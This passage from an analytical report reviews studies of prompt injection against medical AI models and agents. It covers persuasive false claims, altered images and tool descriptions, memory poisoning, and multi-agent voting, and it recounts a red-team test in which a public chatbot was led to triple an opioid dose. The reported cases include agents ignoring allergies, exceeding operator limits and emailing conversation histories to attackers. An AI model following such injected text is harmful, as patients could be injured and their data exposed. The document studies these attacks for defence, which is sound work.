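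In July 2026, Lee and colleagues ran a small check on newer models. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro gave any high-severity answers under indirect injection, but under direct injection their high-severity harm rates were 62.7% and 70.1%, about the same as the older open models.

Their attack success rates under indirect injection are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's rate was 40.6%, but the judge also recorded refusals in 81.2% of the model's answers. If both figures cover the same 64 answers, the judge counted at least a fifth of them as both refusals and moderately harmful.

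### How far the benchmark depends on its judge

The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the 13 models under test, so in the example above it scored its own answers. It also helped build and screen the items. Lee and colleagues chose it because it had the best overall results of three candidates on a separate set of 300 cases that human experts had labelled.

The judge failed to return its scores in the required format in 27.2% of cases, and Lee and colleagues counted every invalid judgment as the worst possible outcome. That is a cautious choice for a safety benchmark, but it means some of the reported harm reflects only the judge's formatting failures.

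The invalid judgments were also very unevenly spread. The published figures imply that, in the tests without defences, about 45% of judgments on direct injections were invalid, compared with about 6% on indirect ones. The extreme case is Meditron-7B, a medical model. Its high-severity harm rate under direct injection was 98.5%, or 66 of 67 answers, but the judge seems to have returned valid scores for only eight of the 67, seven of which were high-severity. The models with the highest reported rates for direct injection are mostly the ones whose answers the judge failed to score. Without the invalid judgments, the direct rates range from 50.0% to 87.5%, which is still high. The Qwen-2.5-72B example under indirect injection does not change, because all of its judgments there appear to have been valid.

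The choice of judge makes an even bigger difference. Lee and colleagues had other models score the same answers to the direct injections. Qwen-2.5-32B, a smaller model from the same family, found high-severity harm in 0% to 37.9% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. Mixtral-8x7B found it in at most 1.8%. For Qwen-2.5-72B's own answers, the main judge's rate was 59.7%, excluding invalid judgments, while both other judges gave 0%.

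Two physicians scored 300 of the answers and agreed 97.3% of the time on whether an answer was high-severity, so clinicians can apply that distinction consistently. But, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between two physicians doesn't show that the automated judge is right. They treat the absolute rates as estimates that depend on the judge, and put more weight on comparisons between models. A fourth judge, Llama-3.1-70B, ranked the 13 models in much the same order as the main judge. Qwen-2.5-32B's ranking for indirect injection matched the main judge's much less closely.

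The most reliable finding is probably that indirect injections produced a larger share of merely moderate harm than direct ones did. This held when Lee and colleagues changed the judge's instructions and the treatment of invalid scores. Neither the 7.8% nor any other single rate from the benchmark is a sound estimate of the risk to patients.

### Medical images from outside the hospital

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The researchers asked models to describe each image and added text, either in the accompanying message or in an image, intended to make the model report that nothing was wrong.

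Clusmann and colleagues made 594 such attacks on four models from 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. The models often missed cancers even without injected text, so they defined the attack success rate as the rise in the share of cancers missed. GPT-4o missed 22% normally and 89% with injected text, a success rate of 67%. The rate was 51% for Reka Core, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33% for Claude 3 Opus. Subtracting the ordinary errors gives lower figures than counting every wrong answer, but it measures the injection's effect more fairly.

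Developers have since replaced all four models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the route that Clusmann and colleagues identified is still relevant. Hospitals routinely receive images from outside imaging providers, on discs or through servers with varying levels of protection, and someone could alter an image before it reaches the hospital's network. The researchers altered the images themselves, so they did not test how easily an outsider could do this. They also used single images, whereas a real scan usually contains many and goes to a radiologist.

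A hospital's text filter for injections will miss words inside an image unless the hospital extracts them first. This applies to X-rays, and also to scanned or faxed letters if the model reads the pages as images.

### False claims that contain no orders

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied persuasive injection on a much larger scale in *MedMisBench*. They started with 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and had a language model write a false statement supporting each wrong option, which produced 48,889 statement-option pairs. The researchers tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

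An attack counted as successful if a model answered the original question correctly but got it wrong after reading one false statement. Attacks succeeded on 51.5% of the initially correct answers, and average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. In most cases the model switched to the option that the statement supported, so the added text usually steered the answer rather than just confusing the model.

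This may have happened because the model accepted the false claim as medical evidence, or because it took any text that pointed to an option as a hint. *MedMisBench* can't separate these explanations. To separate them, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reuses 8,627 *MedMisBench* questions and adds to each a matching cue that names the same wrong option but makes no clinical claim.

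How often a false statement succeeded depended heavily on its apparent source. Statements succeeded 69.5% of the time when they resembled a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure, 65.2% when they were presented as plain fact, and only 18.5% when they appeared as the patient's own belief. Zhou and colleagues assigned the sources at random, and their main findings held when they reassigned the sources on a smaller set of questions.

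This is probably the most useful result for a hospital that wants to know which incoming text to worry about. A false claim in a portal message usually appears as something the patient believes, and the models resisted most claims of that kind, though these still overturned nearly one correct answer in five. The same claim in a referral letter or imported discharge note appears to come from a clinician. A scribe that mislabelled the speaker could therefore make a patient's false claim more likely to be accepted by attributing it to a clinician.

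More capable models weren't necessarily more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, had the best accuracy on the original questions (83.5%) but lost 65.0% of its correct answers to a single false statement. GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate on the original questions but lost 36.1%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little more resistant but made both Gemini models less so, with the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rising from 37.5% to 54.0%. A hospital that chose a model by its score on medical exams could therefore end up with one of the more vulnerable ones.

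The models did much better in a second version of the test, in which Zhou and colleagues gave them a true statement supporting the correct option and false statements supporting all the others. The attack success rate fell to 18.7%, and average accuracy was almost the same as on the original questions. This version may be closer to a real summary, because a patient's record often contains correct information that contradicts a false entry, although it rarely states the right answer so directly.

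A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 cases from three strong configurations to judge how much harm the wrong answers could do. In 34 cases (38.2%), the model had accepted the false claim and given an answer that could cause serious harm. This figure probably overstates the rate for the whole benchmark, because 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% of answers overall. In a separate check of the benchmark items, reviewers judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of cases, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable responses to badly constructed questions.

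### False details in clinical notes

In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short case descriptions, which are closer to a hospital record than exam questions are. They put one invented detail in each, such as a fabricated laboratory test. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. An invented test is a false finding, so this is nearer to a mistaken record than to persuasive injection, but it shows how readily models build on whatever a note contains.

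In the second study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries from the MIMIC research database. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where much of the team works, describes a note with false advice for patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several models accepted the advice as ordinary guidance. The team also tested health myths from Reddit and short scenarios written by physicians.

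Sources differ on the scale of this study. Mount Sinai gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* and Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, give 20 models and more than three million. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that the wording of a claim affects these models more than whether it is correct. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that official-sounding statements did the most damage.

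The third study, *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models a patient's case and two extracts from a guideline, one genuine and one altered. Each model had to choose the more trustworthy extract. Despite its title, the study tested single models rather than working agents, because the models had no tools or memory and answered in a single step.

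The models chose the altered extract in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Their choices depended heavily on the order of the extracts. They picked the first one 72.7% of the time, and their accuracy was 82.3% when the genuine extract came first but 36.7% when it came second.

The models did worst on the changes most likely to hurt a patient. They chose the altered extract 61.7% of the time when the researchers had removed a drug warning, and 54.2% of the time when the extract gave a wrong dose. They chose extracts containing an overt order to the model 43.8% of the time, less often than chance. These figures are approximate because the categories in the paper add up to about 12,000 decisions instead of 10,500.

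In two-thirds of their mistakes, the models described the two extracts as equivalent. This suggests that they often failed to detect the change and then chose whichever extract came first. A missing warning is particularly difficult for any defence, since the remaining text may contain no false statement and no instruction.

### Why the rates differ so much

The effect of an injection depends partly on where the injected text is placed. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, left real patient notes unchanged and put the malicious instructions in the surrounding prompt, where a hospital's own instructions would normally go. GPT-4o's vaccination recommendations fell from 88.1% of patients to 6.5%, and its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 1.0% to 61.2%. These effects are very large, but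 the attacker would need control of the hospital's software or its supplier's, which a patient sending a message does not have.

The studies also mean different things by success, as the table shows. All of the results are for models without added defences.

| Study | Position of the injected text | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | The patient's message, in transit | An unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn | 94.4% |
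| Lee and colleagues (MPIB), direct | The user's question | An answer of at least moderate severity | 74.6% to 100% |
| Lee and colleagues (MPIB), indirect | A document beside the question | An answer of at least moderate severity | 53.1% to 92.2% |
| Clusmann and colleagues | The message or an image | The rise in cancers missed | 33% to 67% |
| Zhou and colleagues | One false statement beside the question | A correct answer becomes wrong | 51.5% |
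| Omar and colleagues | One of two guideline extracts | The model chooses the altered extract | 40.6%, with chance at 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | The operator's own instructions | The answer changes from the baseline | For GPT-4o, vaccine recommendations fell from 88.1% to 6.5% |

One important difference between the studies is how they treat mistakes that models make without any injection. Clusmann and colleagues subtracted those mistakes from their rate. Zhou and colleagues excluded questions that the model had already got wrong. MPIB counts every harmful answer to an injected item, including any that the model would have given anyway. Two teams testing the same model with the same text could report quite different rates for this reason alone.

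The effect of injected text also depends on the task. In most of these experiments, the text bears directly on the one question the model has to answer, so a model that gives it any weight is likely to change its answer. A summary has room for many facts, and the model can leave out a false one or describe it as uncertain. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the main model's summaries left out about three-quarters or more of the false diagnoses, although those entries were already tentative. Even so, a hospital that mainly uses models for summaries should probably give more weight to results like these than to the 94.4% from the chat experiment.

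The experiments used different models at different times, and they do not consistently show newer models to be safer. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more robust than the older GPT-4. The July 2026 check on MPIB suggests that newer models handle altered documents better, but it covered only 64 indirect cases per model and relied on the same automated judge.

### From a simulated rate to a rate in practice

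An experimental success rate is the chance that injected text already in the model's input changes its answer. The number of patients at risk also depends on how often patient-supplied text contains an injection, how often a model reads that passage, and how often a person fails to catch the changed answer. None of these experiments measured those frequencies.

Suppose a hospital's model reads a million messages a year and half of all injections succeed. If one message in 1,000 contains an injection, 500 outputs will change, but if one in 100,000 does, only five will. An experiment would measure a 50% success rate in either case.

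Lee and colleagues state explicitly that MPIB measures harm assuming retrieval has already delivered an altered document, since every indirect item includes one. They also tested three ordinary search tools, which consistently ranked the altered document among the top three results. But each search covered only ten documents, and a hospital's store may hold millions.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of how researchers test medical models, classes both the cancer-image experiment and the 2025 experiment with invented details as unlike real-world use because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the input. This is a bit odd as a criticism of a security test, since attackers deliberately misrepresent input too. But it is a good reason not to treat the results as an estimate of how often clinical models make errors in ordinary work.

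A simulated rate can also be too low, because researchers usually count each attempt separately, while an attacker can try again with different wording. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time. A patient who can see a chatbot's answers could keep trying, but someone who alters a referral letter normally never sees the summary and so has much less chance to learn what works.

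The frequency of injected text is the hardest missing quantity to guess because it depends on people's choices rather than a model's behavior. Measuring it would require searching real messages, letters and uploaded records, as Zhang and colleagues did with résumés.

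## Experiments on groups of models and on agents that use medical records

Some medical AI systems have several language models discuss a case before answering. The idea comes from clinical practice, where a second opinion can catch a colleague's mistake. A group of models might catch injected text in the same way. *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, April 2025) described the vulnerability of such groups as an open question. Sakib and colleagues partly answered it in October 2026, finding that discussion between models does not reliably protect against injection.

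### One model against a team

Sakib and colleagues compared a single model with two published research systems. MDAgents rates the complexity of each case, then gives it to one clinician role, a team of specialists or several teams. MedAgents recruits experts from the relevant fields, combines their analyses into a report, and has them vote and revise it until they agree. The experts in each system all run on the same model. They only exchange messages and can't order tests or change records, so they aren't agents in the sense of software that takes actions.

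The test used 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. At the end of each patient description, the researchers added one passage supporting a wrong answer they had picked at random. They tried eight kinds of passage on every question. Two gave the model orders and six were persuasive injections, such as a note that cited an invented study. An attack succeeded if the system answered correctly without the passage but chose the wrong answer it supported when the passage was added.

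The last two columns of the table are averages of the rates that Sakib and colleagues published for each kind of passage.

| Model | System | Accuracy without injection | Attack success rate, all passages | Orders only | Persuasion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Single model | 90.9% | 28.7% | 42% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MDAgents | 89.3% | 26.8% | 32% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MedAgents | 90.4% | 21.7% | 33% | 18% |
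| Llama-3.3-70B | Single model | 83.2% | 52.2% | 99% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MDAgents | 81.4% | 60.9% | 98% | 48% |

With Qwen, MDAgents did about two percentage points better than the single model, entirely because it resisted more orders. It was no better at resisting persuasion. With Llama, the single model already obeyed nearly every order, and MDAgents was considerably easier to persuade than the single model.

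MedAgents did better, with an attack success rate about a quarter lower than the single model's. On the hardest of three sets of questions from *MedMisBench*, attacks succeeded in 24.6% of cases for MedAgents and 36.7% for the single model, although MedAgents answered only a subset of those questions. Having the models discuss a question until they all agree may therefore help somewhat. But Sakib and colleagues tested MedAgents only with Qwen and a medical model, so it's unclear whether Llama would have benefited too.

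Using the medical model, MedGemma-27B, did not clearly improve resistance to attacks. On 100 of the exam questions, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of cases with MDAgents and 44.9% with MedAgents. MedGemma was not tested on its own, so these figures don't show whether working in a team made it more or less vulnerable.

The teams were also no more accurate than the single models on questions without injected text, so a hospital using either of these two systems would have gained no accuracy on those questions by paying for several models instead of one.

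### Why a majority can repeat the error

A majority vote among models corrects mistakes when the models make different ones. If five models each independently have a 30% chance of choosing a particular wrong answer, the chance that at least three choose it is about 16%. But if each has a 60% chance instead, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time, so the vote makes the result worse. If all five models tend to fail on the same cases, the vote has little effect.

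Injected text in a patient's record makes a wrong answer more likely for every member of the team, because they all read the same record. In MDAgents with Llama, most members of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an injection and almost two-thirds of records with one. When the record contained an injection, the wrong answer they agreed on was nearly always the one the injected text supported.

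Earlier studies of groups of models usually put the attack in one model or in the models' discussion, so the other models still had clean input and could disagree. When the record itself contains the false text, no model in the group has a clean copy.

The arithmetic of voting only partly explains these results, because Llama teams also did worse on some persuasive passages that had misled the single model much less than half the time. One possible reason is that the members read each other's arguments. If one accepts a false claim, the others may then encounter it again as a colleague's opinion, much as a false diagnosis would gain credibility when copied from a letter into a signed note. Sakib and colleagues did not test this explanation.

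A second model would be more useful if it saw different information or had a different task. Sakib and colleagues found that models usually rejected the injected text when asked to check it against the patient's findings alone, and they based a defence on this result.

The experiments used exam questions with short patient descriptions, and both systems were research prototypes running on open models, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial product. The explanation probably still applies, since it holds for any group whose members all rely on the same altered record.

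### Early tests of agents

In an early test of models that can act on what they read, Qiu and colleagues gave medical agents a web browser and an email account, and placed false or malicious text on simulated web pages. The agents passed false information to the user in 30% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Agents running on two DeepSeek models emailed the user's conversation history to the attacker in all 471 attempts, while agents running on GPT-4o did so in 39%.

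Llama 3.2 had the lowest rates, but Qiu and colleagues suspected that it was too weak to follow the malicious instructions. An agent that often fails at its own tasks can appear secure in tests because it also fails at the attacker's.

The models in that study are now old, and it used web pages rather than patient-supplied text. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested a closer case, an application that writes medical reports from consultation records, using five small commercial models. Injected text succeeded in 42% of trials when it was in a record's free-text fields and in 31% when it was in retrieved records. Every model was vulnerable to at least one injection route.

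Kearns then redesigned the application to limit what the models could access. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the diagnosis in the report. The application's task was to write the diagnosis, so limiting the models' access couldn't prevent these changes.

### A simulated clinic

The largest test of medical agents is part of the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a general security platform that simulates more than 50 pieces of software in 14 fields, from email to banking. Its medical part has 642 ordinary tasks, 229 direct attacks and 222 indirect attacks.

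In the simulated clinic, the agent acts as a physician. It can question patients, examine them and order tests, and its tasks include diagnosis, treatment planning and billing. The cases come from medical exam questions, and another language model plays the patient.

An automated attacker wrote the injections and revised them up to ten times, until they worked against a trial agent such as one running GPT-5.1. The researchers then used a selection of the successful attacks on every other agent. The rates therefore measure how well proven attacks transfer to other agents, and are weak evidence of how often an amateur's first attempt would work.

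The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the agent's actions, such as whether it had ordered an unnecessary scan. This is more reliable than asking another model to judge how harmful an answer is, a serious weakness of MPIB.

The table gives the medical results. The first column names the software that connects each model to its tools.

| Agent software | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attack success | Direct attack success |
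|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 66.3% | 47.2% | 71.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 35.8% | 62.1% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8% | 16.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9% | 49.1% | 62.7% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 91.0% | 19.1% | 30.4% |
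| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 48.2% | 43.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3% | 22.9% | 50.7% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 65.9% | 81.0% |

Direct attacks worked better than indirect ones on eight of the ten agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that instructions from the user influence an agent more than text it finds while working. That is plausible, but the two kinds of attack also differed in other ways. They used separate sets of tasks, and a direct attacker could also tamper with the agent's tools and surroundings.

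The software around the model also affected how often attacks succeeded. Direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 71.1% of the time in OpenAI's software but only 43.1% in OpenClaw. Indirect attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in both.

### What the successful attacks did

Five of the eight kinds of attack in this experiment were mainly about money: ordering a costly test, ordering too many tests, prescribing an expensive drug, and two kinds of inflated billing. The other three were changing the diagnosis, ignoring an allergy, and collecting personal information that the task did not need. A 60% attack success rate therefore does not mean that 60% of attacks would have injured a patient.

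Attacks were especially effective at making agents choose expensive options. Indirect attacks made GPT-5.4 order a costly test in 84.6% of cases and prescribe an expensive drug in 86.2%, but never made it order an excessive number of tests. One extra scan can look clinically reasonable, whereas dozens of tests look odd.

In one published example, an agent running GPT-5.4 examined a patient with haemorrhoids after an attacker had altered the description of one of its tools. The agent reached the right diagnosis but also ordered an unnecessary colonoscopy and pelvic MRI. In another, a user persuaded an agent to order 34 tests even though its operator had set a limit below 10. That agent also diagnosed the patient correctly. Grading only the final answer, as most single-model studies do, would have shown no failure in either case.

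The two billing categories are relevant to medical coding, where there is otherwise almost no evidence on injection. Depending on the agent, 8.3% to 87.5% of indirect attacks succeeded in making it bill for more than the case justified. But none of the published examples shows a billing attack that arrives in a patient's message, upload or letter.

The most worrying weakness was the agents' willingness to prescribe drugs despite patients' allergies. Chen and colleagues first tried plain requests that used none of the attacker's techniques. When asked to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, the agents complied in 23.3% to 66.7% of cases, about 47% on average. None of the eight agents in this part of the test complied with a plain request for unnecessary personal information.

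The optimised direct attacks raised the rate at which models ignored the allergy to between 46.7% and 86.7%. With indirect attacks, the rate ranged from 10.0% for GPT-5.4 to 70.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code resisted most other indirect attacks but ignored the allergy in 60.0% of cases, so a model can have a low overall rate of successful attacks and still often fail in one dangerous way.

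Chen and colleagues suggest that models accept an instruction to ignore an allergy because they take it for a clinical judgment. Doctors sometimes have good reasons to prescribe a drug despite a recorded allergy, for example when the record is wrong. Refusing every such instruction would make an agent frustrating to use, but following them without checking is unsafe. The rates for each category are only approximate because the categories averaged fewer than 30 attacks.

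Chen and colleagues describe privacy violations as comparatively hard to cause, which was true for most agents. But direct attacks made Claude Sonnet 4.5 collect unnecessary personal information in 93.3% of cases, the model's worst result in any category.

### Clinical skill and security

Chen and colleagues also conclude that newer models gained clinical skill while their security stayed largely unchanged. Their example is the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in the same software. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose by about 20 points, from 66.3% to 86.1%. Direct attack success fell from 71.1% to 60.4%, and indirect attack success fell from 47.2% to 37.5%. (These figures are from the paper's tables, and its text gives slightly different ones.)

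"Largely unchanged" understates a drop of about ten points, though the newer agent was still far from safe. The results for GPT-5.5 are stronger evidence against the claim. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 completed more ordinary tasks than GPT-5.2 (91.0% versus 68.4%) and had a much lower indirect attack success rate (19.1% versus 48.2%).

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 each completed 91.0% of ordinary tasks in the same software, but indirect attacks succeeded more than three times as often on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This suggests that a model's clinical skill doesn't predict its security. A hospital has to test the two separately, and a new version of a model may improve one much more than the other.

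### Injections that enter an agent's memory

Some agents save past questions and answers to use as examples later, so an injection can affect people who never saw it. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers staff questions by querying a health record database.

All users of the agent share one memory. When someone asks a question, the agent retrieves the stored questions whose wording is most similar and adds them to its input, along with their solutions. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions designed to put a false entry in the memory. In this experiment, the false entry linked one patient's identifier to another patient's record. Another user who later asked about the first patient could get the second patient's data.

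Earlier research had reported that this kind of attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, usually with little or nothing else in the memory. Sunil and colleagues first repeated the attack with an empty memory, using 50 versions of the injected text. It succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B.

They then put six legitimate entries in the memory before the attack. Four were general health questions and two concerned the targeted patient. The success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

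The two models resisted the attack in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent mostly retrieved legitimate entries instead of the false ones. It retrieved only three entries per question, and a colleague's ordinary question mentioned only the first patient, so entries about that patient alone matched it more closely. With Llama, the attack nearly always reached the model's input, but the correct examples there seem to have outweighed it.

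Doubling the number of injected questions from two to four made little difference, but retrieving more entries raised the success rate. It rose to 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 13.33% with Llama when the agent retrieved five entries, and to 38% and 27.27% when it retrieved ten. With six legitimate entries and four injected ones, the agent was probably reading its entire memory in the last test, which a hospital's agent would not normally do.

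Sunil and colleagues argue that real systems hold so many records that the attack would rarely work. This is partly convincing, but the attack's success seems to depend on how many legitimate entries resemble the next question, and a large memory may contain none about a newly referred patient. For that patient, the empty-memory test could be closer to reality. The study also covered just one pair of patients, one target question and two small, older models, so the size of the drop could be very different in other settings.

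The study still shows that tests with an empty memory are idealised, because no correct entries contradict the attacker's. Adding a handful of correct entries removed most or all of the effect. *MedMisBench* showed a similar pattern when a true statement accompanied the false ones. Experiments that present a false claim with nothing to contradict it probably overstate the risk for patients with long, consistent records, but they may be about right for patients whose records are nearly empty.

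### Direct and indirect injection compared with single models

Direct injection succeeded more often than indirect injection in the clinic, and MPIB's tests of single models likewise found it more harmful, with a larger gap. For GPT-5.5, MPIB's high-severity harm rate was 62.7% for direct injection and zero for indirect, whereas the clinic's attack success rates were 30.4% and 19.1%.

MPIB counted severe clinical harm, while Chen and colleagues counted any completed goal, including an expensive prescription. These figures therefore do not show that giving GPT-5.5 tools halves its weakness to direct injection or creates a new weakness to indirect injection.

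"Indirect" also means an altered document in MPIB, whereas in the clinic it can mean an altered tool description, as in the haemorrhoid case. A patient who sends a letter cannot change a tool description. Across all 14 fields, agents were generally more likely to follow injected text in their tools than in their surroundings, such as emails and records. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 41.7% for tools and 22.2% for surroundings. The clinic's indirect rates may therefore be too high for patient-supplied text.

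The experiments by Sakib and colleagues are closer to a hospital's situation in that the injected text was in the patient's record. Their rates of 21.7% to 60.9% suggest that an indirect route gives limited protection when the text looks like a clinical opinion and bears directly on the question.

### What simulated record systems leave out

Simulated systems let researchers attack an agent without endangering anyone, but they simplify what happens after the agent acts. MedAgentBench, a widely available test environment, has 300 tasks written by physicians and records for 100 patients. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the MedAgentBench server acknowledges new orders but does not save them. Researchers can therefore judge the order an agent proposed, but they can't see how a wrong order would affect the agent's next decision or another agent that reads the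 record later.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) has a fuller environment, in which agents can read clinical notes and existing prescriptions and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. It was designed to measure clinical ability, but a similar environment would be good for testing prompt injection because it would include notes and referrals as well as structured data.

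Chen and colleagues built a simpler simulated clinic. If an agent orders a test that the case doesn't mention, the simulation returns a normal result. In a real hospital, an unnecessary test can produce a false alarm that leads to more tests or treatment, so the simulation misses some of the harm. Its patients also come from exam questions, so their records lack years of copied notes, faxed letters and contradictory diagnoses. A long record could bury an injected passage in other text, but it also has more places where someone could insert one.

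The simulation also leaves out people and safeguards. Hospital ordering software often warns about recorded allergies, and a pharmacist may question a prescription before filling it. A physician may have to sign the order, and an insurer may refuse to pay for an unnecessary scan. These checks would stop some of the attacks that succeeded in the simulated clinic. The experiments did not measure how many, because they ended when the agent placed the order or wrote the prescription.

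## Tests of products in use and recorded incidents

Tests of products in use come closer to real care than simulated clinics do, but they are hard to interpret. Outsiders can usually test only part of a product, and several of the best-known tests come from companies that sell AI security and benefit from finding problems. The fullest public record concerns Doctronic, a New York company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah.

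### Doctronic's chatbot and the Utah pilot

Doctronic runs a free public chatbot that discusses users' health and offers them a paid video visit with a physician. The company told Utah that its system had handled more than 14 million chats since September 2023. A separate service lets Utah residents renew some existing prescriptions for $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The state announced the renewal service on January 6, 2026.

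The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for a 12-month pilot, extendable once, in which software authorises prescription renewals. Utah had to suspend some of its rules for the pilot because it normally lets only licensed professionals authorise renewals. Patients first prove their identity through an outside company and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and compares them with pharmacy records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

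The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events, and decides whether clinical guidelines support a renewal. It can renew only drugs on a list of about 190, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

A Utah physician checks every renewal for the pilot's first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal afterwards, and after that they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Later accounts differ. Nonalgorithmic applies the 250 and 1,000 figures to requests within each group of medicines rather than to patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase.

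The agreement's cybersecurity clause covers data leaks, separate testing systems and software integrity, but it doesn't mention injected text. Its benchmarks include how often the AI agrees with physicians and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but none measures resistance to manipulation. Its closest provision to a defence against injection is monitoring software that should correct conversations when they stray from the task.

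### What the outside testers reported

Mindgard, a London security company, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026 and published its findings in March. The testers had no access to the renewal pilot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, they got the chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat false claims about vaccines.

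The injection was direct and relied partly on persuasion, since the chatbot accepted invented regulatory updates as true. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that the targets were among the easiest Portnoy had ever broken.

The changes lasted only for the testers' own session, but within it they could affect medical summaries as well as the chat. Doctronic's software can write a SOAP note, a standard clinical summary, for a physician to read. A false dose in that note would reach the physician, possibly with no sign that it came from the user. Mindgard's test showed that this was possible, but the published accounts do not describe a physician acting on an altered note.

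Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on January 23 and received an automated message on January 25 saying the issue was resolved. On January 27, Mindgard told Doctronic that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic's support system closed the ticket again on January 29. The researchers said the flaws were still there when Axios reported the findings in March.

This timeline is Mindgard's account. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder and co-chief executive, told Axios that the company welcomes responsible disclosure and does its own adversarial testing. His published statement does not address the closed tickets.

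### Doctronic's reply

Doctronic's main objection is that Mindgard tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle said the Utah service is "structurally different" because it gets the patient's medication list from medical records, can renew only existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside clinical databases. Cases with unusual behavior go to a physician. Pavelle also told Axios that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions in Doctronic's nationwide service, and that all of the company's programs exclude controlled substances, whatever a conversation or note contains.

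Pavelle accepted that someone can manipulate a chatbot into producing unsafe text, and called this a known property of language models. But the text did not authorize a prescription or change the service for anyone else. Pavelle said it was "absolutely impossible" for the chatbot to alter the code that restricts prescriptions. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and the other co-chief executive, pointed to a second AI system that monitors conversations for risky behavior or medical emergencies. He also argued that people die when they can't get their medicines, so delaying renewals carries a risk too.

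Much of this reply is convincing, but it describes the pilot's design rather than the result of an attack on it. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Pavelle also referred to medical records, but in May the state described the main source as a record of dispensed prescriptions, which doesn't include the laboratory results or clinical notes in a full health record.

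### The state's replies

Utah responded to the security test separately from its dispute with the state's medical board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, includes a status report from about three months into the pilot. The page acknowledges that an outside red-team test found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that firm blocks prevent unauthorised supply of controlled substances. It told MedCity News that it had known about such risks beforehand and designed the pilot with them in mind.

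The reference to typical users leaves out injection, which is a problem of atypical use. A service can be very safe for people who answer honestly and still fail when someone tries to mislead it.

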